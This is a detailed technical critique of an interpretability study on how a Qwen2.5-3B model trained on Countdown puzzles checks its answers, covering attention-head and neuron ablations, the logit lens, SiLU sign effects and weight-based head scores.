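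A more basic limitation is that the test measures only whether the model still accepts correct results. A model that wrote "not" after everything would get a perfect score. The experiment shows that the model needs these heads to accept a solution, but not whether it needs them to reject a wrong one. It may not need them for that. If the heads pass on a signal only when the numbers agree, the model rejects by default when that signal is absent.

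The logit lens results fit this reading. When Lee and colleagues switched off attention heads after a correct result, words indicating success disappeared from the late layers' predictions. At the last layer, the most likely token was "not", with a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.25 after an incorrect result, and the next most likely tokens were the same in both cases. The ablated hidden state looks like that of an ordinary failed attempt. But most attempts in a search fail, so a model that had completely lost the target might also predict "not" by default. The result therefore does not distinguish between the two designs.

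Lee and colleagues' 100-token test is too short to support their further claim that the ablated model goes on searching indefinitely. Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for every digit, so a typical attempt with its verdict takes about 25 tokens, and the test covers roughly four attempts.

It matters that the ablation applied to every verdict within those 100 tokens. *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* (2025), an earlier set of notes from the project, reports that the steering experiment added the "solved" direction only at the third opening bracket. This probably explains the trace in which the model accepted 52 and then dropped it, since the steering had stopped by the time it next wrote 52. When the steering continued at every later token, the model repeated "Yes! It works!" instead.

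### The puzzle with target 62

*The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* reprints most of a trace that shows the failure. In this trace, the numbers are 11, 5 and 68, the target is 62, and the 29 heads picked by eye are switched off.

| Attempt | Result as written | Verdict with heads on | Verdict with heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 11 − 5 | 47 | (not 62) | (not 62) |
| 68 − 11 + 5 | 62 | (this works) | (not 62 - 11 + 5) |
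| 68 − 11 + 5 | 62 | | (not 62 + 11 - 5) |
| 68 + 11 − 5 | 74 | | (not 62) |
| 68 + 11 + 5 | 84 | | (not 62) |
| 68 × 11 − 5 | 743 | | (not 62) |
| 68 × 11 ÷ 5 | 149.6 | | (not 62) |
| 68 ÷ 11 + 5 | 11.18 | | (not 62) |

With its heads working, the model stops at the second attempt. Without them, it writes 62, writes that the result is not 62, repeats the same combination with the same outcome, and then tries multiplication and division. The trace ends partway through a ninth attempt.

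Turning off the heads causes narrow damage. Only the first of the eight results is wrong (68 − 11 − 5 should be 52), and the model makes the same mistake with the heads on. It also keeps the layout and still copies 62 into its rejections, so it can retrieve the target for that purpose. This output is better evidence of a specific failure than the success rate alone, although it comes from a single puzzle.

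The two strange brackets may be a side effect. A rejection normally names a number different from the result, so the model would almost never have written "62 (not 62)" in training. After the second 62, it continues with a piece of the equation instead of closing the bracket. *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (2025) reports that the base model's judgement of such attempts depends on the same 29 heads.

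### Wrong sums and numbers used twice

A head that matches the written result against the target cannot detect wrong arithmetic or a number used twice. The model's own traces contain several examples of both:

| Target | Attempt | Result as written | True value | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 87 − 38 − 3 | 113 | 46 | wrong subtraction |
| 62 | 68 − 11 − 5 | 47 | 52 | subtracts 5 twice |
| 68 | 60 − 62 + 12 + 34 | 100 | 44 | wrong subtraction |
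| 68 | 60 + 62 − 34 + 12 | 66 | 100 | subtracts 34 twice |
| 68 | 60 + 34 − 62 + 12 | 56 | 44 | adds 12 twice |
| 46 | 38 + 38 − 3 | 73 | 73 | uses 38 twice and omits 87 |

The model rejects all six attempts. Each rejection is correct for the result the model wrote, but none mentions the arithmetic error. Just before the fifth attempt in the table, the model worked out the same sum in a different order and correctly got 44, so it wrote two different values for the same combination in consecutive lines. Only the first error in the table makes the model miss a solution.

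The layout lets the model reject an attempt only by writing "not" and the target, so it cannot report any other error. The model might detect the repeated 38 internally and still write "(not 46)". Testing this would require an attempt that breaks a rule but still reaches the target. None of the printed traces contains one, but two of them would with a different target. If the target in the second row had been 47, the miscalculated result would have matched it. With a target of 73, the last row would have reached it through correct arithmetic, but the equation would still have been illegal. A check that only compared the result with the target would accept both attempts, while the scoring program would give no credit for either.

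Training may have given the model little reason to check more than whether its result matches the target. A wrong sum lands on the target only by coincidence, perhaps once in a hundred times for two-digit numbers, so accepting such results loses the model little reward. Illegal equations are a greater danger, because the model could learn to reach the target by using a number twice. But it could avoid that loss by seldom writing such equations, which would require no check after the result. The traces do not show whether the model learned to avoid illegal equations or to check for them.

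Heads that make surface-level comparisons between numbers also occur outside Countdown. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models detect mistakes in worked arithmetic problems, describes "consistency heads", which respond when numerical values in the solution agree. Intervening on a small number of them was enough to control error detection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model related to the one Lee and colleagues trained. If models detect errors this way, they should have trouble catching a wrong result that the final answer repeats, because the two numbers agree. Countdown partly avoids this weakness because the target comes from the puzzle, so a mistake in the model's calculation does not change the number the result is checked against.

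### Which copy of the target

The selection rule measures attention only to the target in the prompt. Counting the restatement and the rejections, the text contains about $k + 2$ copies of the target after $k$ failed attempts. A head that looks for a matching number has no obvious reason to prefer the first, and if it divided its attention evenly among them, each copy would receive at most

$$\frac{1}{k+2}$$

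A head that reads all the copies equally falls below the 10% threshold after nine failures, so the rule may have missed some of these heads, depending on how long the searches in the sample were.

*The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* describes heads that attend to "previous occurrences" of 62 and names four examples, only one of which is in the paper's appendix table. The other three may have attended mainly to the 62 in the earlier rejection, though the table does not list every head that passed the rule.

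The ablation does not show which copy of the target number a head reads, because setting the head's output to zero removes what it reads from every copy. A direct test would block attention from the result to one copy at a time. Another would change the 62 in the question to 63, leave the 62 in the rejections, and see which number the model accepts. Lee and colleagues ran neither test, so they are inferring that the number compared with the result is the one in the prompt. Testing puzzles that the model solves at its first attempt would also help, since there are no earlier rejections to read.

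To recognise a solution, the model must distinguish a match with the target from a match with any other number. In the puzzle with target 74, the unsteered model gets 52 three times in a row and rejects it each time, even though a duplicate-token head could find an earlier 52 from the second time on. To do more than compare identical tokens, the heads might favour the positions where the target appears, or they might copy information that marks a number as the target, such as the fact that it follows the words "an equation that equals".

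### Matching digit by digit

The number 62 is two tokens for this model. Qwen models have split numbers into single digits since the first generation, which the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes, and *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, lists Qwen2.5 among the models that do so. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's open models instead have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

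In a model of the second type, a head could recognise a two-digit target by comparing one token with another. Qwen2.5 splits a result such as 62 into a 6 and a 2, so the last token is only a 2. A head that looked only for earlier occurrences of that token would also attend to any 2s in other numbers, such as 12, 20 and 52. For the head to pick out 62, the hidden state at the 2 must also encode that a 6 came before it.

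A previous-token head in the usual sense could supply this by copying information about the 6 to the position of the 2 in an early layer, both in the target and in the new result. A target-attending head in a later layer could then match the combined information. This mechanism would resemble induction, and it would be compatible with the layer positions of the heads in the appendix table, which start at layer 4 and are most numerous in layer 17.

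The traces are some evidence that the model compares whole numbers. It rejects 66 when the target is 68, which has the same first digit, and 109 when the target is 49, which has the same last digit. Training would also have discouraged checking only the last digit. About one wrong result in ten shares its last digit with the target, so over seven failed attempts, a model that checked only that digit would have a 52% chance of accepting at least one wrong result ($1 - 0.9^7$). But two examples and an argument about what training rewards are not enough to determine how often the Countdown model confuses similar numbers.

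The split also makes the selection rule less exact, because Lee and colleagues define $t_{\mathrm{ans}}$ as the position of the target without saying which digit they mean. A head that gave 8% of its attention to the 6 and 8% to the 2 would fail a test on either digit, even though it gave 16% to the whole number. The two-step mechanism is untested in this model. Researchers could test it by switching off ordinary previous-token heads in the early layers and counting how often the model accepts 52 or 72 when the target is 62.

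## Feed-forward neurons that promote words of success or failure

All but one of the target-attending heads are at or before layer 22, yet words such as "SUCCESS" still rank highest in the logit lens at layer 28. Lee and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers for the components that promote those words.

### Choosing neurons by their output vectors

A GLU neuron's fixed output vector $v_j$ shows which way it can push the hidden state. Lee and colleagues compared each vector with the two rows of that layer's probe, using cosine similarity:

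$$\cos(v_j, w) = \frac{v_j \cdot w}{\lVert v_j \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In each layer, the 50 neurons with the highest cosine to the "solved" row are the success neurons, and the 50 with the highest cosine to the "not solved" row are the failure neurons. Across the 36 layers, that makes 3,600 of the network's 396,288 neurons, or 0.9%.

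This rule returns 50 neurons per row even in a layer unrelated to the verdict. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048 entries, and in that many dimensions the best 50 of 11,008 random vectors would all have a cosine above roughly 0.06. Lee and colleagues do not report the cosines, so it is unclear how many of the 3,600 neurons have higher cosines than chance would produce. They report that most of the interpretable neurons are in the second half of the network.

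The failure neurons are roughly the ones whose vectors point most directly away from "solved". A two-way softmax depends only on the difference between its two scores, so each training step moves the "solved" and "not solved" rows by equal amounts in opposite directions. Apart from what remains of their random starting values, each row is the negative of the other.

### The words and their opposites

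Lee and colleagues then compared each output vector, and its negative, with the model's vocabulary. In the table, the first number is the layer and the second is the neuron's index within that layer. Italics mark translations from Chinese.

| Neuron | Group | Words promoted | Words promoted by the reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (26, 744) | failure | *failed*, *not enough*, nicht (German "not") | *careful*, *sufficient*, *equal* |
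| (26, 6619) | failure | *lack*, lacks, *difficult* | *not only can*, *good*, *finally* |
| (27, 9766) | failure | *impossible*, neither, *doesn't exist* | might, maybe, *sometimes* |
| (27, 4971) | failure | inefficient, *failed*, disadvantage | successfully, successful, *smooth* |
| (29, 6676) | success | yes, exactly, Yep | *neither*, *not quite*, *never seen* |
| (27, 10388) | success | *optimism*, Relief, .isSuccess | *failure*, *bad*, *mistake* |
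| (30, 8233) | success | correctly, *correct*, accurately | wrong, incorrect, invalid |

These neurons loosely repeat the split between English and Chinese that the logit lens showed in the hidden states. Of the 21 words that Lee and colleagues print for the four failure neurons, 15 are Chinese. For the three success neurons, 15 of 21 are English, but ten of those come from neuron (29, 6676), and the other two neurons promote both languages about equally. Part of the split may come from the vocabulary, because Chinese often builds a negation into a single short word, such as 不够 for "not enough", where English needs two. A list of single tokens that express failure will therefore tend to contain more Chinese.

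A reversed vector promotes the words that the original vector suppresses most. For (30, 8233), those words are close to exact antonyms of "correctly", though they could have been unrelated to the vector's meaning. The failure neurons are less consistent. Reversing (27, 4971) gives "successfully", but reversing (27, 9766) gives "maybe", which is weaker than approval. These are seven examples chosen from 3,600, and Lee and colleagues do not count how often reversing a vector produces opposites.

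### Switching off the success neurons

The word lists show which words a neuron can promote, but not whether the model depends on that neuron. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the logit lens on 300 correct results with the success neurons set to zero. The final probability of "this" fell from 0.98, but "this" was still the most likely word.

The May 2025 revision of the paper gives three different values for the level it fell to: 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in the caption of the main logit-lens figure, and 0.51 (with 0.49 for "not") in the caption of a longer version in the appendix. The discrepancy matters because 0.51 against 0.49 would mean that the model barely distinguished correct results from wrong ones.

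The values plotted in Lee and colleagues' main figure support 0.54. At the last layer, the probability is 0.54 for "this", 0.31 for "yes", 0.04 for "works" and 0.03 for "not". Most of the lost probability has gone to "yes", another word of approval. If 0.03 is the average over 300 samples, "not" can have had a probability above 0.5 in at most 6% of them. These values suggest that without its success neurons, the model still recognises nearly every correct result but gives less probability to the wording it learned in training.

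The same figure shows the leading word in each of the last six layers:

| Layer | Network intact | Success neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | yes (0.64) | SUCCESS (0.24) |
| 32 | yes (0.47) | yes (0.67) |
| 33 | this (0.50) | yes (0.35) |
| 34 | this (0.74) | yes (0.48) |
| 35 | this (0.86) | yes (0.42) |
| 36 | this (0.98) | this (0.54) |

Both columns move from general approval to "yes" and then to "this". In the ablated network, "yes" first ranks highest one layer later than in the intact network, and "this" three layers later. The ablated network's last layer roughly matches the intact network's layer 33. The success neurons seem to speed up a shift that other components can make without them.

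### Switching off both groups

Lee and colleagues repeated the generation test they had used for the attention heads, this time switching off the 50 success neurons in each layer from 18 to 36. The paper reports this as 0.45% of the neurons, which is the share within each layer and about 0.24% of the whole network. In a second condition, they also switched off the 50 failure neurons per layer. This disrupted acceptance more than switching off the success neurons alone, but neither condition matched the near-perfect disruption rate for the attention heads.

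An early test by Lee on a single puzzle shows the same order. Without the success neurons, the probability of "SUCCESS" at layer 26 fell from 0.73 to 0.38. With both groups removed, "this" had a probability of only 0.15 just before the last feed-forward step, compared with 0.08 for "not", and became likely only after that step.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Lee and colleagues tested random attention heads as a baseline but not random neurons, so removing any 50 or 100 neurons per layer might cause some of the disruption. The second condition also removes twice as many neurons as the first. A fairer comparison would remove 100 success neurons per layer in one condition and 50 of each kind in the other. Lee tried removing more success neurons early in the project and found that it made little difference, which suggests that the failure neurons have their own effect, but the evidence is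 an informal remark about one example.

The effect, if it is real, is puzzling because the failure neurons should be inactive after a correct result, so removing them should change nothing. Even if they were active, removing them should make the model more likely to accept the result.

### How an idle failure neuron can promote success

Lee and colleagues explain the effect by the shape of the activation function, SiLU. For a single neuron, the activation is:

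$$m_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)\, u_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the gate input, from $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, and $u_j$ is the second factor, from $W_{\mathrm{up}}$. When $g_j$ is negative, SiLU gives a slightly negative value, whereas ReLU would give zero. An inactive neuron can therefore add a small negative multiple of its vector. For a failure neuron such as (27, 4971), a negative multiple promotes "successfully".

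Suppose a success neuron's vector moves the hidden state one unit towards "solved", and the vectors of ten failure neurons each move it one unit away. The model has just written a correct result. The success neuron is active, with $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, and the failure neurons are inactive, each with $g = -1$ and $u = 2$.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{success neuron:}\quad & \mathrm{SiLU}(3) \times 2 \times (+1) \approx 2.86 \times 2 = +5.7 \\
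\text{each failure neuron:}\quad & \mathrm{SiLU}(-1) \times 2 \times (-1) \approx -0.27 \times 2 \times (-1) = +0.54
\end{aligned}$$

Together, the ten idle failure neurons contribute +5.4 to "solved", almost as much as the active success neuron, for a total of 11.1. This support falls to 5.4 when only the success neuron is switched off, and to zero when all eleven are. With ReLU, the failure neurons would have contributed nothing, so the two ablations would have had the same effect.

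The effect is limited because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at an input near −1.3. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) describes in an appendix how SiLU returns towards zero when the input is very negative. At $g = -10$ it is about −0.0005. A failure neuron therefore helps only when its gate is mildly negative. When the gate is very negative, the neuron is as inactive as it would be under ReLU.

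Small negative values can still matter to a network. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative gate inputs to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, leaving positive ones unchanged. They treated only neurons whose inputs have an unusually irregular distribution. Treating 2% of the neurons in each layer was enough to double perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in Llama and Mistral, while Qwen needed 5%. Treating randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. Negative gates could therefore plausibly contribute to the verdict, but most neurons' negative values seem to matter little, and no one has checked whether the failure neurons are among the exceptions.

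### When the second factor is negative

The worked example assumed that $u$ is positive. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption without stating it, since they infer a negative activation directly from a negative SiLU value. But $u$ can also be negative. When both $u$ and the SiLU value are negative, the activation is positive, and the idle failure neuron pushes towards failure.

Which case applies depends on what the two factors respond to. Three kinds of failure neuron behave differently after a correct result:

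| What responds to failure | $g$ | $u$ | Activation | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gate only | −1 | +2 | −0.54 | success |
| both factors | −1 | −2 | +0.54 | failure |
| the second factor only | +1 | −2 | −1.46 | success |

Lee and colleagues' explanation works for a neuron if only its gate responds to failure. If both factors respond to failure, the explanation gives the wrong sign, and switching the neuron off should make acceptance easier. If only the second factor responds to failure, the neuron promotes success more strongly than it would with a negative gate and a second factor of the same size. It would also promote success under ReLU, because its gate is open.

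The case that breaks the explanation, in which both factors are negative, may be common. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) analysed 12 models, two of them from the Qwen2.5 family. In most neurons, the weights behind the two factors are nearly at right angles, but in several of the neurons examined closely, both factors still respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it makes a neuron more selective because a strong positive activation requires both signals. But when the hidden state points clearly away from the concept, both factors turn negative, so their product is positive.

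A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, another open model, often suppresses the word its output vector appears to promote. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes the vector as promoting "again". In 67.7% of cases, the neuron's gate is open and its second factor is negative, so it suppresses "again". In another 17.34%, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron promotes "again", even though its gate value suggests it should be inactive. The strongest of these activations often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once".

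The names "success neuron" and "failure neuron" also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. As Gerstner and Schütze point out in the earlier paper, reversing both a neuron's output vector and the weights behind its second factor leaves its behavior unchanged, yet the cosine rule would put the two versions in opposite groups. Some of the failure neurons may therefore be success neurons stored with both signs reversed. After a correct result, their gates are open and their second factors are negative, so they promote approval. Switching them off would weaken "this" even if SiLU never gave negative outputs.

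This alternative explains the larger effect of the double ablation at least as well as Lee and colleagues' explanation, and the two could both be true of different neurons. Lee and colleagues plot activations only for the success neurons, so their data do not distinguish between the explanations. Recording $g$ and $u$ for the failure neurons after correct results would show how many fall into each row of the table. Kong and colleagues' method could test the explanations causally, by raising the failure neurons' negative gate inputs to zero. This should weaken "this" about as much as switching those neurons off if idle gates are responsible, but change little if the neurons are active under reversed signs.

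### Reinforcing the verdict

Neither explanation has the selected neurons comparing the model's result with the target. The ablation also shows that the success neurons are not the only route from that comparison to the written verdict. After a correct result, the leading word remains "this" without the success neurons, whereas it becomes "not" with attention heads off. Information about the match must therefore also reach the output through other components. The remaining 99% of the feed-forward neurons are obvious candidates, since a neuron can help to promote "this" without being among the 50 in its layer closest to the probe's direction.

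Lee had suggested much the same in a working note from February 2025, before the project turned to the attention heads. On that view, the neurons reinforce the model's decision to write "this" or "not", and they are part of verification but may not be necessary for it. An earlier representation would have to activate them, and Lee expected to find its source in the attention heads.

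## How the heads drive the neurons, and how much of a circuit this is

In the final version of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested the link Lee had expected between the attention heads and the success neurons. They recorded the activations of the top success neurons after correct results, with the network intact and then with three target-attending heads in layer 17 switched off. Most activations fell sharply, to about zero or below. Neurons whose activations turned negative may have switched from promoting approval to promoting words such as "incorrect".

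The drop shows that the heads influence the neurons, but not that they do so directly. The output vectors of success neurons resemble the "solved" direction, so these neurons would probably become less active after any change that made the model treat a correct result as a failure. A head in layer 17 can also affect a neuron in layer 30 indirectly, through the dozen layers between them. The plot doesn't show the same neurons after a wrong result or with three random heads switched off, both of which would be useful comparisons. To connect the heads to the neurons more directly, Lee and colleagues examined the weights.

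### Receptive fields and polytopes

In neuroscience, the receptive field of a nerve cell is the range of stimuli that makes it fire. Lee and colleagues borrow the term for the set of hidden states that give a GLU neuron a positive activation:

$$S_k = \left\{ x \in \mathbb{R}^d \;\middle|\; \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\mathrm{gate}}^k\, x)\,(w_{\mathrm{up}}^k\, x) > 0 \right\}$$

Here $k$ is the neuron, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, and $w_{\mathrm{gate}}^k$ and $w_{\mathrm{up}}^k$ are the rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ that belong to that neuron. For a set $K$ of neurons, the hidden states that activate all of them together form the intersection

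$$S_K = \bigcap_{k \in K} S_k$$

Lee and colleagues call this region a polytope, a shape with flat faces. They claim that the hidden state enters the success neurons' polytope once the model has verified its solution. In Countdown, the target-attending heads move the hidden state into this polytope, and different components might do this in other tasks.

The name fits only roughly, because a GLU neuron's activation is also positive when both of its factors are negative. Each receptive field is therefore two opposite wedges, and if it contains $x$, it also contains $-x$. Intersecting $N$ such fields can produce up to $2^N$ separate pieces. The piece relevant to verification is presumably the one where every factor is positive, because a neuron with a negative gate input can activate only weakly relative to the size of its inputs.

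The existence of such a region is not evidence of a verification mechanism. Requiring both factors to be positive in 200 neurons puts 400 linear conditions on a vector with 2,048 entries. If the weight rows are linearly independent, some vector always satisfies these conditions, so 200 neurons picked at random would have a polytope too. The claim is informative only if hidden states lie inside the region after correct results and outside it after wrong ones. The plotted activations partly support this, but Lee and colleagues do not report how often all the neurons are positive at once, and a single negative neuron puts the hidden state outside.

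Another difficulty is that the success neurons are spread over layers 18 to 36. Each neuron reads the hidden state of its own layer, so no single hidden state is read by all of them. Strictly, each layer has its own region, and the claim is about a series of hidden states, each entering the region for its layer.

### Scoring a head by its weights

Lee and colleagues then asked which target-attending heads have output weights that would excite the success neurons. They gave each head $A$ a score:

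$$\mathrm{score}(A) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(w_{\mathrm{gate}}^i W_O W_V\right) \cdot \left(w_{\mathrm{up}}^i W_O W_V\right)$$

$N$ is the number of success neurons included, and the two $w^i$ are the weight rows of neuron $i$. $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV circuit. It is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, although the paper gives it the dimensions of a vector, so each expression in brackets is a list of 2,048 numbers. SiLU acts on each number in the first list, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

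Suppose the head gives all its attention to a position whose hidden state is 1 at one coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The matching entry of the first list is then the gate input that neuron $i$ would receive from the head, and the matching entry of the second list is the other factor in the neuron's activation. The score sums the activations that the head would cause by itself over all 2,048 such inputs and averages the total over the neurons, so it can be computed from the weights alone.

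The score adapts an older measure of communication between components, the composition score:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

$W_1$ describes what an earlier component writes into the hidden state, and $W_2$ describes what a later component reads from it. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The composition score is 0 when the later component reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and it cannot exceed 1. Lee and colleagues replace $W_2$ with the two sets of neuron weights and include the activation function. They do not divide by the norms of the matrices, so a head can get a large score just because its weights are large.

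The composition score works poorly on whole matrices in real language models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had established which heads pass information to which. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. A clear signal appeared only when they split each head's matrix into single-direction components. One of the 64 components of a head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average with the later head it feeds. The Countdown score uses whole matrices and probably contains similar noise, though Lee and colleagues limit its effect by ranking only heads that already attend to the target.

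A further weakness follows from the formula. For small inputs,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) \approx \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{4}$$

so the score is roughly half the average dot product of the two lists. If a head's output changed sign, both lists would change sign too, and their dot product would stay the same. A head that suppresses the success neurons could therefore score about as high as one that excites them. Only the squared term distinguishes the two, and for entries around 0.01 it is some 200 times smaller than the main term. Gerstner and Schütze's finding that the two sets of weights are nearly at right angles in most neurons may make matters worse, because the main term could then be close to zero and small irregularities would decide the ranking.

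The score also treats each head as the neuron's only input. Suppose that three heads each add 1 to a neuron's gate input and 1 to its second factor, and that nothing else contributes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one head:}\quad & \mathrm{SiLU}(1) \times 1 \approx 0.7 \\
\text{two heads:}\quad & \mathrm{SiLU}(2) \times 2 \approx 3.5 \\
\text{three heads:}\quad & \mathrm{SiLU}(3) \times 3 \approx 8.6
\end{aligned}$$

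If the three heads were scored separately, their scores would add up to 2.2, about a quarter of their joint effect. The neuron would also stay active if one of the heads failed.

Layer normalisation also rescales the hidden state before each feed-forward step, so a head's contribution has less effect when the rest of the hidden state is large. Feed-forward layers between the head and the neuron can amplify that contribution or cancel it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out interactions between heads and the steps between layers. This kind of ranking is a reasonable way to choose which heads to switch off first, but only switching them off can show that they matter.

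### Three heads or seventeen

With $N = 200$, Lee and colleagues ranked the target-attending heads by score and switched them off cumulatively until the intervention succeeded in every test case. This took three heads (14, 11 and 10 of layer 17), about 0.5% of all the heads in the network. Because the search stops only at a perfect score, the final set's high success rate is built into the method, and the finding is how few heads were needed to reach it.

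An appendix to the paper reports how many heads the search needed under other ranking rules. One rule ranks heads by their attention to the target. Another compares each head's OV circuit with the average weights of the success neurons, and another compares it with the probe. The last column below shows how many top-ranked heads it takes to include all three layer-17 heads.

| Ranking rule | Heads needed | Heads 10, 11 and 14 of layer 17 | Trio complete at |
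|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 50 neurons | 15 | all three | 15th place |
| Score, 100 neurons | "100", but 6 listed | all three | 6th place |
| Score, 200 neurons | 3 | all three | 3rd place |
| Score, 300 neurons | 12 | all three | 12th place |
| Attention to the target | 8 | 10 and 14 | never |
| Similarity to neuron weights | 17 | 11 and 14 | never |
| Similarity to the probe | 17 | all three | 9th place |

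The entry of 100 heads must be an error, since only 33 heads were available and the row lists six. It probably repeats the number of neurons from the same row. If 6 is correct, the seven searches found a median of 12 heads, and "as few as three" describes the lowest result. The count also does not change steadily with $N$, going from 15 to 6 to 3 and back up to 12.

The lists still support the trio better than their different lengths suggest. They are not sorted by layer or head number, so they most likely follow the order in which the heads were switched off. If so, all four searches that used the score ended as soon as they had switched off the last of the three heads. With 300 neurons, for example, the search had switched off eleven heads, including 14 and 11, without complete success. It switched off head 10 next and then stopped.

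The order also suggests that the three heads can partly substitute for one another. Head 14 comes first in three of the lists, and each of those searches had to continue, so removing head 14 alone does not fully prevent the model from accepting solutions. Removing 14 and 11 together, or 14 and 10, does not fully prevent it either. The neuron in the worked example would behave the same way, staying active at a lower level until its last input disappeared.

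Disabling verification does not require removing the whole trio. The eight heads chosen by attention do not include head 11, and one of the sets of seventeen heads does not include head 10. Head 14 is the only head in all seven sets.

The probe's ranking is harder to reconcile with the other results. The search that used it had removed the whole trio by the ninth head but continued to seventeen. If removing the trio is enough to stop acceptance, removing six other heads as well should not have restored it. Perhaps one accepted solution among the 300 test cases kept the search going, since the main text describes the trio's effect as only near perfect. Or perhaps some of the other six heads normally work against acceptance, and removing them made it easier. Lee and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

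The three heads are also not fully independent, because they share key and value matrices. Each layer of Qwen2.5-3B has sixteen heads with their own query matrices but only two sets of key and value matrices, each shared by eight heads. Heads 10, 11 and 14 use the same set, so they extract the same information from any given position. They differ in which positions they attend to and in how they write the information into the hidden state.

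Lee and colleagues compare the trio with random sets of three heads from the whole network. Most such sets contain no target-attending head, so the baseline cannot show whether these three are special among the 33 target-attending heads. Testing all 5,456 possible trios of those 33 would be practical if each test measured only the model's next-word prediction at the bracket instead of generating 100 tokens.

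### Removing, restoring and swapping

The three heads are necessary as a group for accepting correct results, although the order of the lists suggests that no single one is necessary. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the three are sufficient. A direct test would switch off all 33 target-attending heads, which stops the model from accepting solutions, and then turn only these three back on. Acceptance would return if the three are sufficient, but not if they also need some of the other 30.

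Setting a head's output to zero is also an imperfect test of necessity, because it removes both the part of the output that is constant across attempts and the part that varies. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where only the constant part seemed to matter. Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small relative of the Countdown model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

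Those neurons pass the same kind of test as the Countdown heads. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed their signal, but there was no evidence that the signal contained anything about the country.

The three Countdown heads could likewise supply something that every acceptance needs but that is the same for right and wrong results. Swapping activations between attempts would test this. *In-Context Algebra*, a study of how transformers complete sequences of algebraic facts, measures the importance of attention heads in this way, by what *In-Context Algebra* (2025) calls the indirect effect. Applied to Countdown, the measure would be

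$$IE = P(\text{this} \mid h_{\mathrm{correct}} \rightarrow \text{wrong attempt}) - P(\text{this} \mid \text{wrong attempt})$$

where $h_{\mathrm{correct}}$ stands for the outputs of the three heads during a correct attempt. The researcher saves those outputs, inserts them at the same points of a wrong attempt, and measures how much more likely "this" becomes. The reverse swap would insert outputs from a wrong attempt into a correct one.

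A swap would also help decide whether the heads detect a match or only fetch the target for later layers to compare, since the attention patterns fit both designs. Take the puzzle with target 62, where the model gets 47 and then 62. If the heads respond only to a match, their outputs differ between the two attempts, and swapping them should make the model accept 47. If the heads always fetch the target, they fetch 62 in both attempts, so the swap would change little, even though setting the heads to zero disables acceptance. Outputs taken from a different puzzle with target 47 should still make the model accept 47 in that case.

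Swaps also need controls. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Inserting the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made Qwen3-1.7B begin its answer with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 cases. But activations from an unrelated question also reduced the same model's preference for the correct answer, typically by about 85%, so part of the effect was disruption. For Countdown, a suitable control would be to insert head outputs from one wrong attempt into another, which should leave the verdict at "not".

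The link between heads and neurons needs a separate test. A researcher could switch off the trio while holding the success neurons at their activations from the intact network. If the model then produced "this" again, the heads would be acting on the verdict through those neurons. This could explain only part of the heads' effect, since the success neurons are not the only route to the verdict. The head score cannot identify the other routes because it covers only connections to success neurons.

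### One circuit among many

Lee and colleagues take the alternative subsets as a sign that they have identified a critical component rather than a full circuit. The only finding they regard as robust is that turning off a small number of target-attending heads can disable verification. The experiments support that position for accepting correct results. A full circuit would also include the parts that combine the digits of a number, the parts that make the comparison if the heads only fetch the target, and the remaining routes to the output.

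It might not be the only circuit, either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2. Their main example is a standard test in which the model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must continue with "Mary". They required each circuit to work with all other connections set to zero, and penalised their search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both solved every example but shared only 96 connections. After twenty searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

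From those 11, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three connections that solved 86.7% of the examples by itself. Cutting any one of the three in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. The Countdown trio seems similar, in that the group matters but losing any one member has little effect.

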